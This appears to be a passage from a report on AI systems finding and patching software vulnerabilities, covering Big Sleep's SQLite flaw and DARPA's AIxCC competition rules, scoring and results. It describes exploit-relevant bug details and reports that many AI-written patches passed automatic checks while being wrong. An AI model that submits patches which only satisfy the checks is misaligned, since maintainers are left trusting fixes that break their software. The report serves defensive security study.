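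The SQLite bug was not the first real bug found with a language model. On 17 August 2024, Alfredo Ortega replied to Wheeler's post on the oss-security list that he had found one in the operating system OpenBSD almost six months earlier. He had used Mistral-Medium, a commercial language model, with a simple tool that he released as open source. The bug was a heap overflow in the kernel code that forwards network traffic to groups of machines. Such an overflow can corrupt the kernel's memory, so it was potentially much more serious than a null pointer bug in SQLite. In his message, Ortega does not say how much of the work he did by hand or mention an automatic patch.

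On 1 November 2024, Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent it had developed with Google DeepMind, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite. The team wrote that Team Atlanta's discovery had inspired it to test the agent on SQLite and look for a more serious flaw. It used its own method, not Team Atlanta's.

That method was to look for variants of earlier bugs. The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite, removed the trivial ones and gave the agent each change with its description. They asked it to look for related problems the developers had not fixed. The agent, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, could read the code and run test inputs in a debugger.

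In the successful run, the agent began with a theory about a different part of the code. Its first test failed because a module it needed was not installed, so the agent switched to `generate_series`, a built-in feature that produces a table of numbers. The new test crashed SQLite through a bug the agent had not been looking for. After the crash, the agent explained the fault precisely and wrote a short query to trigger it.

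The faulty function used column numbers to choose a position in a small array, but it did not allow for −1, the special number SQLite uses for a row's internal identifier. Given −1, it subtracted 1, got −2 and wrote to memory in front of the array. The write damaged a pointer that the function used moments later, which could probably have let an attacker take control. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw in early October, on the day they received the report and before the faulty code had appeared in a release.

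Big Sleep's result is also better evidence for language models, because the researchers tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing and failed after 150 hours of processor time, even though their starting inputs contained the necessary keywords. They acknowledged that their fuzzer, AFL, is poorly suited to SQL, and thought a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as effective as their agent. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out that fuzzing could have found the flaw, but Team Atlanta published no such test for its own bug.

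Google Project Zero believed that this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. The word "exploitable" excludes Team Atlanta's bug. Ortega's bug, an overflow in OpenBSD, is harder to exclude. The claim probably holds only if his simple tool does not count as an agent or if the overflow was not exploitable.

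## How did the semifinal shape the final round?

According to Zhang and colleagues, the semifinal exposed two flaws in the competition's design, which the organisers corrected for the final. In the semifinal, a system could patch only the bugs it had triggered itself, and preparing each program separately took a great deal of engineering. The final differed in many other ways, but the sources link few of those changes to the semifinal.

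### Patches without a proof

In the final, a system could submit a patch for a bug it had never triggered. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the organisers applied the patch, rebuilt the program and ran the functional tests. After the deadline, they ran the patched program on every known input that triggered the same bug, including inputs from all seven teams and the organisers. The patch earned points only if it stopped every crash.

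This made it harder to score with a patch that blocks one crashing input while others still reach the faulty line, but it could not detect a patch that stops every crash and also changes what the program is supposed to do. Zhang and colleagues measured this weakness by giving the final's bugs to two general-purpose patching agents. Human reviewers judged 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's to be wrong, although all had passed the automatic checks. One patch stopped a crash in an image library but gave the wrong colours along the edges. The finalists with the most accurate patches had lower rates, at 16% for Team Atlanta and 21% for Trail of Bits.

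Only three teams, Theori, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse, tried to patch bugs without a proof, and all three delayed these patches to limit the damage from mistakes. Lacrosse's system waited until 30 minutes before the deadline. Team Atlanta writes that its system could also patch bugs without a proof but that the team chose not to, and credits Theori with three correct patches of this kind.

Team Atlanta also attributes Theori's low accuracy (44%, compared with Team Atlanta's 91%) to this approach. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute it to bursts of invalid submissions for a few projects, probably because Theori's system wrote many patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. If so, patches without a proof may have contributed little to the low accuracy. Theori lost 16 points to the accuracy penalty and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

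The new rule also helped some systems by accident. Three systems fixed bugs they had not triggered in the networking tool shadowsocks, because the same mistake occurred five times in one function and their patches corrected every instance.

### One format for every program

The semifinal borrowed from the design of OSS-Fuzz, but DARPA warned teams not to assume that the semifinal's projects would follow the format exactly. For the final, the organisers used OSS-Fuzz itself, where each project comes with standard build instructions and harnesses that a fuzzer can run directly. They made 48 scored challenge projects from 24 such programs. Teams could also prepare on similar material, and lkmidas reports that 42-b3yond-6ug collected more than 200 known bugs from over 80 OSS-Fuzz projects, although not all of the bugs were usable.

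The common format did not prevent every failure. The network analyser Wireshark had 47 harnesses of about 21 gigabytes each, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it filled the disks of two systems. Team Atlanta found a flaw in its own system a few hours before the deadline. To avoid altering harnesses, the system skipped patches for any file with "fuzz" in its path, but the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of their test projects. The team fixed the rule in time, but later found that the scored projects did not have such names.

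For the final, the organisers also dropped the Linux kernel, the project on which the semifinal's systems had done worst. lkmidas reports the removal without explaining it, but the new format is a likely reason, since fuzzing the kernel takes special tools.

### Changes with other causes

Each finalist had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models in the scored round, which opened in late June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours. Teams managed their own machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, so they could add processors for fuzzing or pay for graphics chips to run a model. Zhang and colleagues link this freedom to the smaller field, since the organisers had only seven teams to support. It therefore came from the semifinal reducing the number of teams, rather than from a flaw the semifinal had exposed.

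Three unscored practice rounds preceded the final, in April, May and June. Zhang and colleagues describe them as part of a general plan to find problems early and do not name a semifinal failure as the cause. The second round exposed a problem with filename length that stopped Trail of Bits' system after three of 18 projects. In the third, the system found or patched bugs in 20 of 26 projects, according to Trail of Bits.

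DARPA also lifted its ban on custom models, provided that teams published them and the organisers could reproduce them. The change mattered little because only one team used a model that it had adjusted, although Trail of Bits had thought this might be the most significant policy change. The scoring guide does not explain the change, and none of the finalists' accounts attributes it to the semifinal.

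The tasks also changed in the final. In 32 of the 48 projects, systems performed a "delta scan", for which they received a program and a single set of changes to examine. In the other 16, they performed a "full scan", in which the bugs could be anywhere in the code. Systems also had to judge whether some alerts from static analysis were correct. DARPA wanted these tasks to resemble the work of open-source developers, who check new code, whole releases and reports from other tools.

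### A different way of scoring

The semifinal multiplied one overall count by bonuses for variety and accuracy. The final scored each project separately and added the results:

Challenge Score = AM × (VDS + PRS + SAS + BDL)

VDS scores proofs of vulnerability, worth up to 2 points each, and PRS scores patches, worth up to 6 each. SAS gives up to 1 point for correctly judging an alert. BDL gives up to 7 points for a bundle, which links a proof, a patch and an alert for the same bug, and deducts points if a link is wrong. Proofs, patches and judgements lose value steadily, falling to half at the deadline.

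Suppose a system earns 2 points for a proof submitted immediately and 4.5 for a patch submitted halfway through the allotted time. Linking the two correctly adds half their combined value, 3.25, for a total of 9.75. A wrong link would subtract 3.25 instead.

The accuracy multiplier became gentler:

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of a system's submissions on a project that were accurate. A system that was right half the time lost only 6% of its points on that project. The server also reported when a patch failed the functional tests. These failures carried no penalty, so a system could correct the patch and try again. The final round dropped the bonus for covering different types of bug, but a patch was still worth about three times as much as a discovery.

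### What the teams changed

Trail of Bits describes Buttercup 2.0 as "essentially a from-scratch rebuild", although it still divided the work between language models and conventional tools. The team wanted the new system to handle more complex analysis, scale up or down easily, and tolerate errors better. Language models still wrote seeds for the fuzzer, but they could now also look for a vulnerability themselves and write an input to prove it existed.

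Build errors had stopped 42-b3yond-6ug's semifinal system, so the team made testing and stability its priority. But it wrote the components that choose and submit patches shortly before the final deadline, and it lost most of its patch points because of a submission bug. Team Atlanta built several independent systems under one name, so that one could fail without stopping the others.

That precaution probably decided the result. Team Atlanta won with 393 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219 and Theori with 211. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability, since Team Atlanta scored throughout the round while the other two largely stopped scoring after the third and fourth of its seven phases. If Theori was right that it had won the semifinal, it fell from first to third. DARPA published no semifinal ranking, so how the other teams' positions changed is unknown.

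### Comparing the results

| | Semifinal (2024) | Final (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Competing systems | About 40 | 7 |
| Scored challenge projects | 5 | 48 |
| Planted vulnerabilities | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real-world bugs, by DARPA's count | 1 | 18 |

On stage in August 2025, Carney showed that the finalists had found 77% of the 70 planted vulnerabilities and patched 61%. An editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) later corrected the total to 63, which matches the number in Zhang and colleagues' study. The numbers found and patched did not change, so the percentages rose to 86% and 68%.

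DARPA's article also says the systems patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified, but that figure is the share of all planted vulnerabilities. In the final, the systems patched 43 of the 54 they found, or 80%. The semifinal systems patched 68% of those they found, so the patch rate for found vulnerabilities improved by much less than the headline figures suggest.

Counts of real-world bugs vary too. DARPA announced 18, 11 of them patched by the systems, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, with 12 patched. In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste reports 27 issues that the security company Ada Logics reproduced after the final. Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which handled the reports to developers. Some of the 27 were not security problems by the developers' own standards. The Apache POI project, for instance, tells users to expect any type of error when its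 software processes a document.

### Why the systems do not explain the whole rise

The rise from 37% to 86% partly reflects an easier or at least more familiar test. The final round dropped the kernel, used a standard format, and in delta scans gave teams one set of changes to examine instead of a history of many commits. In the delta scans with planted bugs, those changes ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines. A crash no longer had to come from a sanitizer, so an input that made a program hang could also count.

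Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers, without language models, on the harnesses that could reach the bugs planted in the final, for up to six hours each. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 bugs, or 54%. Conventional tools in good laboratory conditions therefore did better on the final's bugs than all the teams combined had done on the semifinal's.

The language models had also improved. Teams in the semifinal had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Carney's slides list Claude Sonnet 4 among the three most-used models for each of four finalists. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were among the top three for both Team Atlanta and Theori, though Team Atlanta still relied on GPT-4o too.

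Larger budgets explain less of the final's results than they might seem to. Teams could spend about $1,000 per scored project on language models, ten times the semifinal's limit, but none spent all of it. According to figures published by Trail of Bits, Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse each spent less than $100 per project on models, which would have been within the semifinal's limit. 42-b3yond-6ug still earned the second-highest score for finding bugs. However, it spent far more on computing, about $800 per project, and fuzzers benefit from more processors and longer runs.

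Some of the drop in patching time, from two hours in the semifinal to 45 minutes in the final, may reflect systems submitting patches sooner to avoid losing points. The final's scoring formula deducted points for every delay, while the semifinal's did not reward speed.

Better systems almost certainly account for part of the improvement. The seven finalists found a larger share of the bugs than about 40 systems had in the semifinal, even though a smaller field has fewer chances to catch each bug. Six of the seven each found between seven and 16 bugs that the plain fuzzers missed. The gain over fuzzing was clearest in Java, where fuzzing alone found only four of 23 bugs, yet DARPA reports that the systems had similar success rates in Java and C. Zhang and colleagues credit language models for much of the advantage over fuzzing, but they did not test the systems with individual parts removed.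 It is unclear how much of the improvement came from newer models and how much from the teams' engineering.

### What became of the systems

Kathleen Fisher, director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, explained in DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025) that teams had to publish their technology to receive their prize money. Four finalists released their code on the day of the results, and all seven had by late September. The official archive now holds these versions alongside the semifinal ones.

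The seven systems' code was published, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half a year later the systems were still largely unusable outside their original teams. The winning version of Atlantis, for example, needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that the organisers had since shut down. That finding is a little harsh on Trail of Bits, Theori and FuzzingBrain, which had released standalone versions. Chin and colleagues, several of them members of Team Atlanta, built a framework for running such systems locally. After adapting Atlantis to it, they found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects.

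DARPA and ARPA-H also set aside $1.4 million for finalists that used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive, which interviewed DARPA and several teams, reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and earned $830,000. The article describes a limit of $10,000 per project, but the totals better fit a payment of $10,000 per vulnerability.

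Some teams have reported more vulnerabilities, which may overlap with the 83. Woeste credits FuzzingBrain with 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Developers had confirmed 43 of them and fixed 36. 42-b3yond-6ug, which had reported the semifinal's only kernel bug, searched Linux again after the final and found 12 vulnerabilities in the kernel and related components.

The general-purpose models of late 2026 are far better at finding vulnerabilities than the models the semifinal teams could use. Zhang and colleagues date a marked improvement to early 2026 and cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company considered too dangerous to release to the public.
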